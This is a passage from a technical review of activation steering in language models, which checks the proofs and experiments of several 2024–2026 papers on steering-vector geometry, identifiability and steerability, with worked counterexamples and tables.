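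1. Let w be the steering vector's part in the normal plane, at phase φ. Let pᵢ be the length of concept *i*'s part in the plane and δᵢ its angle. The concept's push is the inner product pᵢ × |w| × cos(φ − δᵢ).
2. The net effect is the push of the target, with length p_c and angle δ_c, minus the sum of the other pushes.
3. A sum of cosines in the same variable φ is itself a cosine, so the other pushes add up to |w| × B cos(φ − δ). Here B and δ are the length and angle of the other concepts' combined part.
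4. Suppose some function always gave the right sign. For fixed steering and difference vectors, it can give only one answer. But many mixes share the difference vector, so we can choose one with B smaller than p_c, which makes the net effect positive, and one with B larger than p_c, which makes it negative. The function must be wrong about one of them.

### The gap in the proof

None of the works discussed so far checks this proof, so the objections below are new, unpublished analysis, but each takes only a short calculation to verify.

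The gap is in step 4. Lemma 4.2 guarantees that different mixes exist, but it does not show that any two of them differ in the required way. Comparing B with p_c also does not settle the sign of the net effect. Suppose w has length 1, p_c = 1, B = 0.5, the target's part is at 90 degrees to w, and the others' combined part points the same way as w. The net effect is then 1 × 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, even though B is smaller than p_c. The comparison would settle the sign if the target's part and the others' combined part pointed the same way, within 90 degrees of w.

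The balance condition rules this out, because it makes the others' combined part exactly opposite to the target's and equally long. B therefore always equals p_c, and neither of the two mixes in step 4 can exist. The net effect is always twice the target's own push, as the earlier inner-product calculation showed.

In the other reading of the appendix, the lengths pᵢ belong to unweighted concept directions, so B can differ from p_c. But the hypothesis treats concept directions as fixed, and two mixes with the same difference vector have the same axis. This makes B and p_c the same for both mixes, so step 4 again lacks its two cases, unless one mix leaves a concept out entirely.

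### A repair that conflicts with a premise

The theorem's statement can still be true even though the proof fails. Two of the mixes that produce (1.2, 0) show that it is, if we allow every mix:

| | Mix 1 | Mix 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a_c, a₁ and a₂ | (1, 1, 0) | (−1, −1, 2.4) |
| Difference vector | (1.2, 0) | (1.2, 0) |
| Target's part at right angles to the axis | (0, 0.8) | (0, −0.8) |
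| Net effect of steering with (1, 0.5) | 0.8 | −0.8 |

In two dimensions, the normal plane shrinks to a line, so the phase is only a sign, up or down. Steering upwards is favourable for mix 1 and unfavourable for mix 2. The steering vector and the difference vector are the same for both mixes, so no function of them can give the right sign for both. To get an actual plane, we can add a third coordinate and give each mix one unit of each of two further concepts, with directions (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which leaves both signs unchanged.

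However, the target's weight in mix 2 is −1, so the end point contains less of the target than the starting point. Gao and colleagues define the axis as leading from the original activation to an output that expresses the target, which implies that the target's weight should rise. Changing t does not avoid this conflict, because the target's weight is 1 + t and the favourable side flips exactly when this weight changes sign.

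The same holds in any number of dimensions. Let v be the steering vector, u the vector of length 1 along the difference vector, and α_c the target's weight. The target's part lies in the normal plane, so its dot product with w equals its dot product with the whole steering vector. This gives

net effect = 2α_c × [a_c·v − (a_c·u)(u·v)]

For mix 1, this is 2 × 1 × [1 − 0.6 × 1] = 0.8, as in the table. The formula does not include the other concepts or the normal plane. If the target's weight is positive and its direction is known, anyone can calculate the sector from the steering vector and the difference vector.

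If the steering vector is *s* times the target's direction, with *s* positive, the bracket in the formula equals s × [1 − (a_c·u)²]. This is never negative, because a_c·u is a cosine and its square is at most 1. Steering exactly along the direction of a target with positive weight therefore never falls in the low-sensitivity sector, whatever the input. Under this definition, low sensitivity occurs only if the steering vector deviates from the target's direction, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that steering varies because of representation geometry "rather than imperfect steering vectors".

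If the target's direction is unknown, the sector can be unknown too, even when the concepts don't overlap. Suppose two concepts have the orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each gains one unit, so the difference vector is (1, 1), and we steer with (1, 0.5). If the target is the first concept, the bracket is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If it is the second, the bracket is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. The signs differ, so a researcher who doesn't know which direction belongs to the target cannot tell the sector.

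### A definition under which the theorem holds

These results use the inner-product definition of a sector. If we instead use the expansion coefficients with the smallest sum of squares, the theorem holds even if the target's weight is positive and its direction is known. Consider five concepts in three dimensions. The target is "polite", and each mix combines it with a different pair of the other four:

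| | Mix 1 | Mix 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target's contribution | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Other contributions | (1, −1, 2) and (1, −1, −2) | (1, −3, 2) and (1, 1, −2) |
| Difference vector | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Coefficients when steering with (3, 1, −2) | 1/3 for the target, −2/3 and 1/3 for the others | −1/3 for the target, −1/3 and 2/3 for the others |
| Sector | high sensitivity | low sensitivity |

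The target contributes the same amount in both mixes, but the sector changes because the other concepts differ. This supports Gao and colleagues' central geometric claim better than their own proof does. Under this definition, steering exactly along the target's direction still never falls in the low-sensitivity sector. The example does not establish which definition, if either, matches how a language model responds.

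### Whether the mix can affect the output

Interventions that reach the same point in the idealised output space give the same output. So if two mixes share both the original activation and the difference vector, the target must appear at the same steering strength for both, even if the mixes belong to different sectors. In a real model, this also requires the activations at all other positions in the text to match.

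Different mixes can therefore lead to different outcomes only if the inputs also differ in some other way, such as in their original activations. The function in Theorem 4.3 does not take the original activation as an input, although researchers have already measured it to compute the difference vector.

Even when concepts don't overlap, the effect of steering can be unpredictable if the prediction ignores the original activation. Suppose a model represents a target concept along (1, 0) and a rival concept along the orthogonal direction (0, 1), and writes about the target whenever the activation's first coordinate exceeds its second. One input starts at (0, 0) and another at (0, 1). Adding the difference vector (2, 0) makes the model write about the target for both inputs. Steering with multiples of (1, 0.5) produces the target at any positive strength for the first input, but only at strengths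 above 2 for the second. The steering vector and difference vector are the same for both inputs, so the different results are due entirely to their original activations.

Gao and colleagues call the hidden sectors "an intrinsic source of uncertainty", and Gao says in the slides that steering instability "is not noise". "Intrinsic" is justified in a narrow sense, because if the mix matters, measuring the two vectors more precisely will not reveal it. But the word also suggests that no measurement could remove the uncertainty, which the theorem does not show. By hypothesis, the target's direction is the same for every input, so researchers can estimate it better with more data. They can also use the original activation to predict the outcome. The most that follows is that the sector cannot be identified from two particular vectors.

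### Using sparsity to identify the mix

Researchers could also try to recover the mix by assuming only a few concepts change between the two activations. Suppose two mixes of at most *k* concepts give the same difference vector. Subtracting one mix from the other gives a list in the null space with at most 2*k* nonzero entries. If every set of 2*k* concept directions is linearly independent, the only such list is all zeros, so the two mixes are the same.

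If the directions are random in 2,048 dimensions, every set of 2,048 directions is almost certain to be linearly independent, so no two mixes of up to 1,024 concepts would produce the same difference vector. To identify the mix, a researcher would still need to know the directions, measure the difference vector almost without error and search an enormous number of combinations. With imperfect measurements, the mix can be recovered reliably only if it contains far fewer concepts.

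The sparsest mix may also be wrong. In the two-dimensional example, the sparsest mix that produces (1.2, 0) is 1.2 units of a₂ and none of the target. If the true mix is (1, 1, 0), a researcher who relies on sparsity alone will conclude that the target did not change. Requiring a positive weight for the target rules out this mistake and leaves (1, 1, 0) as the sparsest mix.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use many difference vectors to learn the directions and the mixes together. Their autoencoder rebuilds each difference vector from a short list of concept changes, under a limit on the average number of changes. They prove that it recovers the true changes if the data meet these conditions:

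- The activations are linear in the concepts.
- The concepts that vary within the pairs have linearly independent directions, so there are at most as many of them as dimensions.
- The changes are diverse enough to span every combination of these concepts.
- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include changes in every other varying concept.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously.

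The second condition removes the null space on which Lemma 4.2 depends. The model can still store more concepts than it has dimensions, because concepts that stay fixed within every pair cancel out of the difference vectors. But the guarantee no longer applies if the pairs together vary more concepts than the model has dimensions.

Without the sparsity limit, Joshi and colleagues can recover the changes only up to an invertible linear transformation, so each learned component may blend several concepts. In a case with two concepts, some pairs differ only in the first and others only in the second, so their difference vectors fall on two lines. If the autoencoder's components point along those lines, it needs one nonzero number for each vector. If either component points elsewhere, it needs two for the vectors on at least one of the lines. The limit on the average number of changes therefore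 rules out the blended solutions.

Even then, the order and scale of the components remain unknown. The scale can be negative, so a component may point from polite to rude instead of from rude to polite. The sign matters for sectors because reversing the target's direction reverses the favourable side, but one labelled pair is enough to determine the sign.

The method worked best on simple data. Joshi and colleagues tested it on final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B, using a score that equals 1 when the learned components match the concept labels perfectly. On word pairs with two correlated concepts, the method scored 0.90, compared with 0.58 for GemmaScope, a published collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders. Its advantage was smaller for sycophancy (0.71 against 0.63) and almost disappeared for refusal (0.62 against 0.61). Linear probes trained with labels scored 1.00 for sycophancy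 and 0.90 for refusal.

The proof requires the autoencoder to have the same number of components as there are varying concepts. Nobody knows how many concepts vary in ordinary text, so Joshi and colleagues gave the autoencoder as many components as the activation has dimensions. In a separate test, the score dropped substantially when there were more components than varying concepts, although steering accuracy improved. Sparsity can therefore identify mixes in carefully limited data, but researchers cannot confirm that real conversations meet the proof's conditions.

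Researchers could also determine the mix by taking extra measurements. In the two-dimensional example, the null space has one dimension, so measuring the change in one of the three concepts would determine the whole mix. With 20,480 concepts in 2,048 dimensions, researchers would need at least 18,432 independent measurements. These would have to add information that the difference vector doesn't contain, such as ratings of how the text itself changes. But under the inner-product definition, researchers can determine the sector from the target's direction and the sign of its weight, without knowing the full mix.

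### Many steering vectors, one behaviour

*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) also presents a theory of non-identifiability based on null spaces, but it addresses a different question. The paper claims in Proposition 1 that for every steering vector, infinitely many others, pointing in different directions, produce the same observable behaviour. It assumes that the later layers are smooth almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied, and that at least some changes to the activation affect the output.

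Their main argument uses the Jacobian J, a table of how fast each token's score changes as each number in the activation changes. For a small steering strength *s*,

change in scores ≈ s × Jv

If v₀ is in the null space of J, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have approximately the same effect. For example, suppose the scores depend only on the first two of three coordinates. Adding (1, 2, 0) then has the same effect as adding (1, 2, 5), so someone who sees only the scores cannot tell which was added.

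This argument works only if the Jacobian's null space contains a nonzero vector, and the stated assumptions do not guarantee that. Venkatesh and Kurapath consider a typical model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and 4,000 numbers per activation. Its Jacobian can have a rank of 4,000, in which case only the zero vector has no effect. They argue that the effective rank is much lower because a model's outputs vary in relatively few ways. However, effective rank excludes directions with small effects as well as those with none. A low effective rank therefore supports near-equivalence at low strengths, but their definition requires identical outputs for every prompt and every strength.

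A vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another, so v₀ must be in the null space for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath explain that adding prompts does not narrow the choice if all the prompts share a null space, but they do not prove that the prompts share one. The proposition can be false at the last layer. If the differences between output vectors span the activation space, any two different steering vectors change the log-odds of at least one pair of tokens by different amounts.

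Venkatesh and Kurapath's second argument is that changing the coordinates and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate alters the steering vector but not the outputs. They acknowledge that this does not help someone who steers a model with fixed weights. The two vectors are equivalent only when each is added to its own version of the model, and adding them separately to the same version can produce different outputs.

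Approximate non-identifiability is still plausible at intermediate layers, but it differs from the unpredictability that Gao and colleagues describe. Proposition 1 concerns which steering vector caused a known effect, while Theorem 4.3 concerns what effect a known steering vector will have. A researcher may be able to predict what a particular vector does without being able to identify the "true" politeness vector.

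Venkatesh and Kurapath also propose sparsity as a remedy, but they mean that the steering vector has few nonzero entries. A vector for a single concept can have thousands of nonzero entries, so this assumption does not identify a mix of concepts.

If part of a steering vector's deviation from the central axis lies in the Jacobian's null space, that part has almost no effect at low strength, whatever its phase, so some errors would be harmless. Sectors could then matter only for the part of the deviation that changes the later layers' output.

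## Interventions on language models that test the predicted geometry

Nobody has a list of a real model's concept directions, so researchers cannot compute an input's normal plane or sectors from their definitions. Gao and colleagues instead looked for indirect evidence by mapping how steering works near single inputs and testing three consequences of the geometry across many inputs.

### Mapping the loss around one input

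The map needs steering vectors that suit one particular input. Gao and colleagues obtained them with a method that Dunefsky and Cohan published in 2025, which keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the steering vector itself. In an example from Gao's slides, a user asks for help with a crossword puzzle and the target concept is C/C++ syntax. The method raises the probability of an answer that expresses the concept and lowers the probability of the model's original answer. It does so by minimising a loss:

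loss = −Σ log P(target token) − Σ log(1 − P(original token))

The first sum is over the tokens of the target answer, and the second is over the tokens of the original answer. The published formula uses the target answer in both sums. This is presumably a mistake, because its value would be smallest when each target token had a probability of one half. The version above follows the paper's description in words.

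The map takes four steps:

1. Subtract the last-token activation of the plain prompt from that of a prompt that demands the concept. This gives the input's difference vector.
2. Set 20 limits on the steering vector's length, from 0.1 to 2 times the length of the difference vector. For each limit, start from the difference vector scaled to that length and take 30 optimisation steps.
3. Find the principal components of the 20 resulting vectors. Use the first as the central axis and the next two as the normal plane.
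4. At each position along the axis, steer at 30 phases and 5 distances from the axis, and record the loss.

In the C/C++ example, the loss fell steadily along the axis at the best phase and tended to rise at the worst. The good and bad phases stayed roughly the same along the axis, and the concept appeared in the text earlier at the good phases. When the target was HTML/CSS attributes and the prompt was the same, the bad sector was narrower. In another case, both sides of the plane expressed the concept at step 6, but from step 10 only the good side did. A large enough push can also override the sectors, and in one case it produced the concept at every phase.

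The map compares vectors that differ only in phase, so it is the most direct test of the claim that the angle to the axis does not determine the outcome.

### What the principal components measure

Gao and colleagues built 2,451 of these cylinders for 99 concepts, using layer 9 of Gemma-2B-IT, which Google trained to follow instructions. On average, the first component accounted for 79% of the variance among the 20 vectors, and the first three accounted for 95%. They conclude that three directions summarise the local geometry faithfully.

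Much of the first component's share of the variance comes from the starting points. Before optimisation, the 20 vectors are all multiples of one difference vector, so the first component accounts for 100% of the variance. Optimisation reduces this to 79%, and a dominant component would remain unless the steps moved the vectors far from where they started. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026), which uses the same method on models that take both images and text, warns that one example may not be enough to reach an optimum in a limited number of steps. Repeating the runs from random starting vectors would show how much of the axis comes from the optimisation.

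The second and third components are harder to dismiss. Twenty vectors vary around their mean in at most 19 dimensions, so if the optimisation had moved them in unrelated random directions, the 21% of the variance outside the first component would be spread over the other 18 at roughly 1.2% each. The second component held 12% and the third 4%, so the runs deviated in a common pattern.

That pattern need not be the theory's normal plane. Suppose the optimised vectors were (1, 0.2), (2, 0.4) and (3, 0.6), and the starting vectors lay along the first coordinate. Each optimised vector would be 11 degrees away from the starting vectors, but all three would lie on one line, so the analysis would find a single component and no plane. More components appear only if the optimised vectors depart from a straight line as the length limit rises. The probe's plane therefore reflects how the path of optimised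 vectors bends, whereas the theory defines the plane by the concepts that make up one difference vector. Gao and colleagues neither show that the two planes coincide nor report the angle between the first component and the difference vector, which the theory takes to be the axis.

### The random-direction control

As a control, Gao and colleagues replaced the principal components with random directions and mapped the loss again:

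| Measure | Optimised directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 38.72 | 39.80 |
| Standard deviation of the loss | 3.43 | 1.16 |
| Range of the mean loss along the axis | 6.05 | 1.59 |
| Range of the mean loss across phases | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The phase effect is probably real, since it is about seven times as large as in the control, but it is only about a twelfth as large as the effect of moving along the axis. If the whole change came from the first sum in the loss, the phase effect (a loss lower by 0.51) would make the target answer about 1.7 times as likely, and the axis effect (a loss lower by 6.05) would make it about 420 times as likely. The 0.51 is an average over all five distances from the axis, including zero, where phase makes no difference, so it may understate the phase effect far from the axis.

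The control changes both the axis and the plane, so the two phase ranges come from different neighbourhoods of the input. Randomising only the plane and keeping the optimised axis would separate the plane's effect from the axis's.

A larger difficulty is that nearly any smooth loss has good and bad sectors of this kind. For a small push of length r at phase φ within a plane,

change in loss ≈ −G × r × cos(φ − φ₀)

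Here G is the length of the part of the loss's gradient that lies in the plane, and φ₀ is the phase at which the loss falls fastest. Moving in half of the plane's directions lowers the loss and moving in the other half raises it, whether or not any concepts overlap. A random plane contains very little of the gradient, so its map is almost flat. The cylindrical hypothesis adds the claim that the half that lowers the loss lies around the target concept's own right-angle part. Researchers could check this by estimating the target's direction from other inputs and comparing it with the phases of lowest loss, but the published maps do not include that comparison.

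For a small push, anyone who has the model's weights and a target answer can calculate the gradient and use the formula to get φ₀ from it. A measurement on the model can therefore reveal the sector even if, as Theorem 4.3 claims, the steering vector and the difference vector do not determine it.

### The tests on 100 concepts

For the broader tests, Gao and colleagues sampled 100 concepts from the text, code and mathematics concepts in AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. For each concept, they recorded the model's answers to 100 questions, with and without an instruction to express the concept. They steered Gemma-2B-IT at layers 9 and 13 and Llama 2 7B Chat at layers 16 and 24, and later repeated the tests on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

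They also varied which tokens they steered and computed steering vectors in four ways, to see whether the results depended on the method. By their description, two of these methods are the difference of means under different names.

Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged whether each steered answer was normal, related to the target concept, or corrupted. One human annotator checked 102 answers and agreed with the judge on 94% of them. Half of the answers were corrupted, and those are probably the easiest to recognise. The annotator agreed with the judge on 84% of the answers it called normal. Errors at this rate matter little for averages over many answers, but a single error can change the strength at which a concept seems to appear on a particular input.

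### Shrinking the right-angle part

According to the hypothesis, the part of a steering vector at right angles to the axis makes the concept appear sooner but also damages the text sooner. Gao and colleagues therefore split the steering vector for each test input into a part along that input's difference vector and a part at right angles to it. They shrank the right-angle part from full length to zero in 25 steps and tried 25 steering strengths at each step.

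As the orthogonal component shrank, both the concept and corrupted output appeared only at higher intervention strengths. The text was most stable with no orthogonal component. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same trade-off.

Shrinking one part of a steering vector also shortens the whole vector, and Gao and colleagues did not compensate for this. For example, a vector of length 10 at 60 degrees to the axis extends 5 along the axis and 8.7 at right angles to it. Removing the right-angle part halves the vector's length, and so halves the steering applied at the same nominal strength. Weaker steering would delay both the concept and the corruption under almost any theory. Rescaling the shortened vector to its original length would have distinguished between the two explanations.

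The averages also can't be used to check the prediction specific to sectors, that shrinking the right-angle part of a steering vector should delay the concept on some inputs and hasten it on others. They show only a delay. In the earlier "polite" example, removing the right-angle part of (3, 1, 0), which lay in the high-sensitivity half of the plane, lowers the reading for "polite" from 2.24 to 1.34. Removing it from (3, −1, 0), which lay in the low-sensitivity half, raises the reading from 0.45 to 1.34. Perhaps most inputs were on the high-sensitivity side, as we would expect if the steering vectors lay close to the target's direction, or perhaps the loss of length outweighed everything else. Counting the inputs on which shrinking hastened the concept would have tested the prediction directly.

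*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports a loosely parallel case, in which a raw steering vector was meant to make Gemma-2-9B-IT explain things by analogy. On a question about how computers open a connection, the vector worked at strength 1, but at strength 2 the model got stuck in a loop, mostly repeating the word "Imagine", which accounted for about 10% of the vector's length. Cleaned vectors caused no such collapse in seven examples, each from a different model. This fits the idea that unwanted content in a steering vector damages the text, though one failure on one prompt is weak evidence.

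In the slides, Gao concludes that pushing only along the axis gives the most stable output. This requires the difference vector for that particular input, which a user can get only by first prompting the model to express the concept on the same input. By then, they already have an answer that expresses it.

### Fitting steerability to an angle

Another test concerns the claim that the difference vector determines the normal plane. Gao and colleagues measured a concept's steerability by fitting a straight line to the share of successful answers as strength rises, then dividing its slope by the length of the steering vector. If θ is the angle between the steering vector and the difference vector v_d, they predict

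steerability ∝ |v_d|^(m+n) × sin^m θ × cos^n θ

where m and n are positive exponents. The cosine stands for the push along the axis and the sine for the push at right angles to it. That the two multiply is an assumption, and it sits badly with the rest of the hypothesis. At θ = 0 the sine is zero, so the formula gives no steerability at all for a vector exactly along the axis, yet Gao and colleagues describe such a vector as ideal and sufficient to activate the concept.

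To test the formula, they fixed the total exponent k = m + n, tried different ways of dividing it between m and n, and kept the highest correlation across concepts between the two sides of the formula. They repeated this for different values of k. The highest correlation had a single peak, at the same k where the p-value was lowest. They take this peak as support for the idea that the difference vector determines a plane.

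A search over exponents is bound to find a better fit than a formula fixed in advance, and Gao and colleagues do not describe correcting the p-values for the search. The formula is largest where tan²θ = m/n, so with different values of m and n it can also fit steerability that rises with the angle, falls with it, or peaks anywhere in between. Because θ reflects the whole deviation from the axis, it does not depend on the plane, and a correlation with θ cannot show that the difference vector determines the plane.

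There is also a mismatch between the derivation and the statistic. The derivation requires dividing steerability by the length of the difference vector to the power k, but the formula for the correlation divides by the length of the steering vector. That length is tied to the angle. If many difference vectors of equal length L have the same cosine with one another, their average has a length of about L cos θ. Two invented concepts, equally easy to steer, show the consequence for k = 2:

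| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each difference vector | 10 | 10 |
| Angle θ | 37° | 60° |
| Length of the steering vector | 8 | 5 |
| Steerability | 1 | 1 |
| Steerability ÷ (length of difference vector)² | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Steerability ÷ (length of steering vector)² | 0.016 | 0.040 |
| sin²θ, the angle term when m is close to 2 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

Dividing by the length of the steering vector creates a false relation between steerability and angle, which disappears when the divisor is the length of the difference vector.

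The peak may have a similar origin. Gao and colleagues call their statistic a "Pearson rank correlation", which mixes the names of two different measures. If they used ranks, multiplying both exponents by the same factor would not affect the angle side, because raising positive numbers to a positive power keeps them in the same order. The height of the curve would then vary with k only because of the division by length. The test supports some connection between angle, length and steerability, but provides little evidence about the plane.

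### Comparing inputs with similar difference vectors

The remaining test is whether an input's difference vector determines its sector. If it does, two inputs with similar difference vectors should respond similarly to the same steering vector. For each input, Gao and colleagues recorded the steering strength at which the concept first appeared. Then, for pairs of inputs for the same concept, they compared the cosine similarity between the difference vectors with the gap between the two strengths.

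The correlation was −0.034 (p > 0.05) in Gemma-2B-IT at layer 9 and 0.019 (p = 0.297) in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at layer 24. If the sector were predictable, the correlation would have been clearly negative, because similar difference vectors should go with small gaps.

Judging from the p-values, the test used far fewer pairs than the data could supply. The 50 test questions for each of 100 concepts give 122,500 possible pairs, enough to make a correlation of 0.019 highly significant. A p-value of 0.297 for that correlation corresponds to about 3,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues do not state how many pairs they used or how they chose them. If the concept never appeared on an input, there is no strength at which it first appeared to compare, so the test may have left out the clearest failures of steering.

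Even 3,000 pairs are enough to rule out a strong linear relationship between the two quantities as measured. But the null result fits several explanations besides Theorem 4.3:

- The measurements may be noisy. The strengths lie on a coarse grid, each depends on short answers of at most 32 tokens, and the judge makes errors.
- The difference vectors may not have been similar enough. The theorem concerns inputs with the same difference vector, whereas the correlation covers pairs at every level of similarity.
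- Something else may determine the response, such as the original activation, which differed between the inputs in each pair.
- Some other function of the steering vector and the difference vector may predict the response. The test tried only the cosine between difference vectors.

Testing Gao's claim that steering instability is not noise would therefore require a different experiment. Researchers could steer the same input repeatedly, with small changes to the sampling and the judge, and measure how much the first strength varies. Any variation beyond that amount would need an explanation other than noise, but Gao's might not be the right one.

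### Right-angle vectors that change little

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) report experiments that seem to contradict the claim that the right-angle part is important. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at a middle layer towards five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They then added to each steering vector a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it and compared the models' answers to 100 prompts, using pretrained classifiers to score the answers for the trait.

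The study measures the change as Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, and treats values below 0.2 as negligible. Averaged over ten random vectors for each trait, d was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Chance alone would give an average size of about 0.11 for two independent groups of 100 answers, so the random vectors had almost no detectable effect. In a larger sample of 50 random vectors per trait, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. They exceeded 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama.

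How surprising this is depends on the length of the steering vectors, which Venkatesh and Kurapath do not give. If a steering vector has length 10, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles turns it by less than 6 degrees. They also do not report Cohen's d for steering compared with no steering, so a small difference between two steered versions could mean that both work equally well or that neither has much effect.

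The same doubt applies to their comparison of two ways to compute a steering vector. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, so they pointed in largely opposite directions, but the scores differed by only d = 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret this as a sign that very different vectors can have the same effect. We would also see this result if neither vector changed the classifier's score much.

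Some results clearly depart from equivalence. In a test that included other topics and genres alongside the original kind of prompt, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind. The paper attributes this to the higher variance of the classifier scores for these traits. But Cohen's d is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, so more variance would make d smaller for a given difference.

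The appendix reports a test with longer right-angle vectors, equal in length to the steering vector. The test measures how far the scores of all possible next tokens move. Adding a right-angle vector moved them 85 to 105% as far as the steering vector did in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and 54 to 84% as far in Llama.

Venkatesh and Kurapath nevertheless count the test as support, because replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores even further. Geometry alone would produce this result. If two vectors of equal length each move the scores by the same amount in unrelated directions, replacing one with the other changes the scores by √2 times that amount. The change from adding a vector should therefore be about 0.71 (1/√2) times the change from replacing one, and Qwen's ratios ranged from 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, so there could be a real effect in that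 model.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate that 86 to 94% of the activation space is inert is also weak. It counts the directions in which activations barely varied over 200 prompts. If they took one activation per prompt, the activations could vary in at most 199 dimensions, however many of the model's 4,096 or 2,048 dimensions affect its output. They acknowledge that they did not check whether these directions match the Jacobian's null space, which their proof relies on.

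### Can both sets of experiments be right?

The findings conflict partly because the two teams use "right angle" differently. Gao and colleagues measure the angle from the difference vector of one input, whereas Venkatesh and Kurapath measure it from the averaged steering vector. The interventions also differ, since one team removed a part that the steering vector already had, while the other added a random part.

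In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector usually has only a small component in any given plane, as calculated earlier. If only a few directions at right angles to the axis influence whether a concept appears, adding a random vector would barely change the trait, but shrinking a component along those directions could still change it a great deal. The flat map in Gao and colleagues' random control fits this explanation.

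The explanation holds only if the right-angle part of a real steering vector is more than random error. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) gives some evidence that it is. Its method splits steering vectors into several interpretable components, such as disease and treatment for a set of medical questions. Similar themes reappeared with different random seeds, although the number of components varied.

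Models also respond very unevenly to different directions. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) turned activations towards various directions, usually at layer 2, and measured the resulting change near the end of the network. Small changes in any direction had little effect, which could by itself explain why adding a vector of length 1 did so little. Larger changes affected Gemma-2-9B more along concept directions for wealth and gender, computed from pairs of contrasting prompts, than along random directions. By one measure, the most sensitive direction was about 70 times as sensitive as the least.

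In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) examined the average Jacobian from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to its final layer. They found that a small number of directions accounted for most of the effect on later activations, but caution that the remaining "quiet" directions are not necessarily an exact null space and may matter in some contexts. In their experiments they kept 1,536 of the 2,304 directions as "live", so the number that matters may not be very small.

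The token-score test is consistent with this picture if we distinguish changing the output from changing the trait. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, adding long random vectors changed the scores about as much as steering did. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that these changes are scattered across the vocabulary and do not consistently favour, say, polite words over rude ones. However, they measured the traits only when adding vectors of length 1, so nobody has shown that a long random vector leaves politeness unchanged.

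Researchers could test the reconciliation directly by repeating the shrinking test but, instead of removing the right-angle part, replacing it with a random vector of the same length that is also at right angles to the axis. This would keep the steering vector's length and its angle to the axis fixed. If the concept still appeared as early as before, the particular directions in the right-angle part would not matter. If it appeared later, that would mean those directions had helped it appear.

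## Statistical studies of which concepts and inputs can be steered

Other researchers have steered models towards dozens of concepts, measured how well it worked for each, and looked for properties of the activations that correlate with success. If researchers can measure such a property before steering, they could use it to choose which concepts to try. Most of these studies average success over many inputs to get one score per concept, so they provide less evidence about whether anyone can predict the effect on a single input.

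### Reversed effects on single inputs

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the effect of steering varies between inputs. The study steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat with difference-of-means vectors, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and opinions. A typical question gives a statement, such as one about working unobserved, and asks whether the model would say it, with the options "(A) No" and "(B) Yes".

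For each question, they took the model's score for the answer that matches the behaviour and subtracted its score for the other answer. They measured this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is their measure of steerability. A slope of 2 means that each extra unit of strength raises the difference by 2, and a negative slope means that steering pushes the model away from the intended behaviour.

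Every behaviour had some inputs with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half the inputs had them. Where steering worked poorly on average, the slopes often formed two clusters, sometimes one positive and one negative.

Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to the format of the answers. Steering worked better when the matching answer was labelled with a particular letter, such as B in a dataset about accepting a new goal and A in one about self-awareness, even though they had balanced the letters in the training data. In some datasets, the letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variance, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

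A steering vector's bias toward one answer letter could reverse its effect on half the inputs. Suppose the vector raises the matching answer by 0.5 on every input but also raises B relative to A by 1. The total effect is 1.5 when B is the matching answer and −0.5 when A is. The average is still 0.5, but the effects form two clusters. Tan and colleagues did not show that this happens, but in such a case the letter that determines the sign of the effect can be read in the question.

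Average steerability was more consistent. The two models ranked the datasets similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). Each model's ranking also stayed similar when instructions for or against the behaviour were added to the prompts, with correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steering vectors therefore often still work when the prompt changes, although Tan and colleagues found several concepts for which they did not.

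### Agreement and separation in 36 datasets

Braun asked why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. For each of 36 datasets of the same kind, he computed a steering vector in Llama 2 7B Chat from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test inputs overall, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

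His first predictor was directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual difference vectors and the steering vector. The two difference vectors in the earlier example, (2, 1) and (2, −1), are each about 27 degrees from their average, so their agreement is 0.89.

His second predictor was how well the positive and negative activations separate along the line through their two means:

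d′ = distance between the means / √(average of the two variances)

If the means are 2 apart and both variances are 0.25, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With the same means but variances of 4, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily.

Both measures had statistically significant rank correlations with the average effect and with the share of reversed inputs. Across seven ways of writing the training prompts, 9.5 to 22.5% of inputs were reversed in the six most steerable datasets, compared with about half in the six least steerable.

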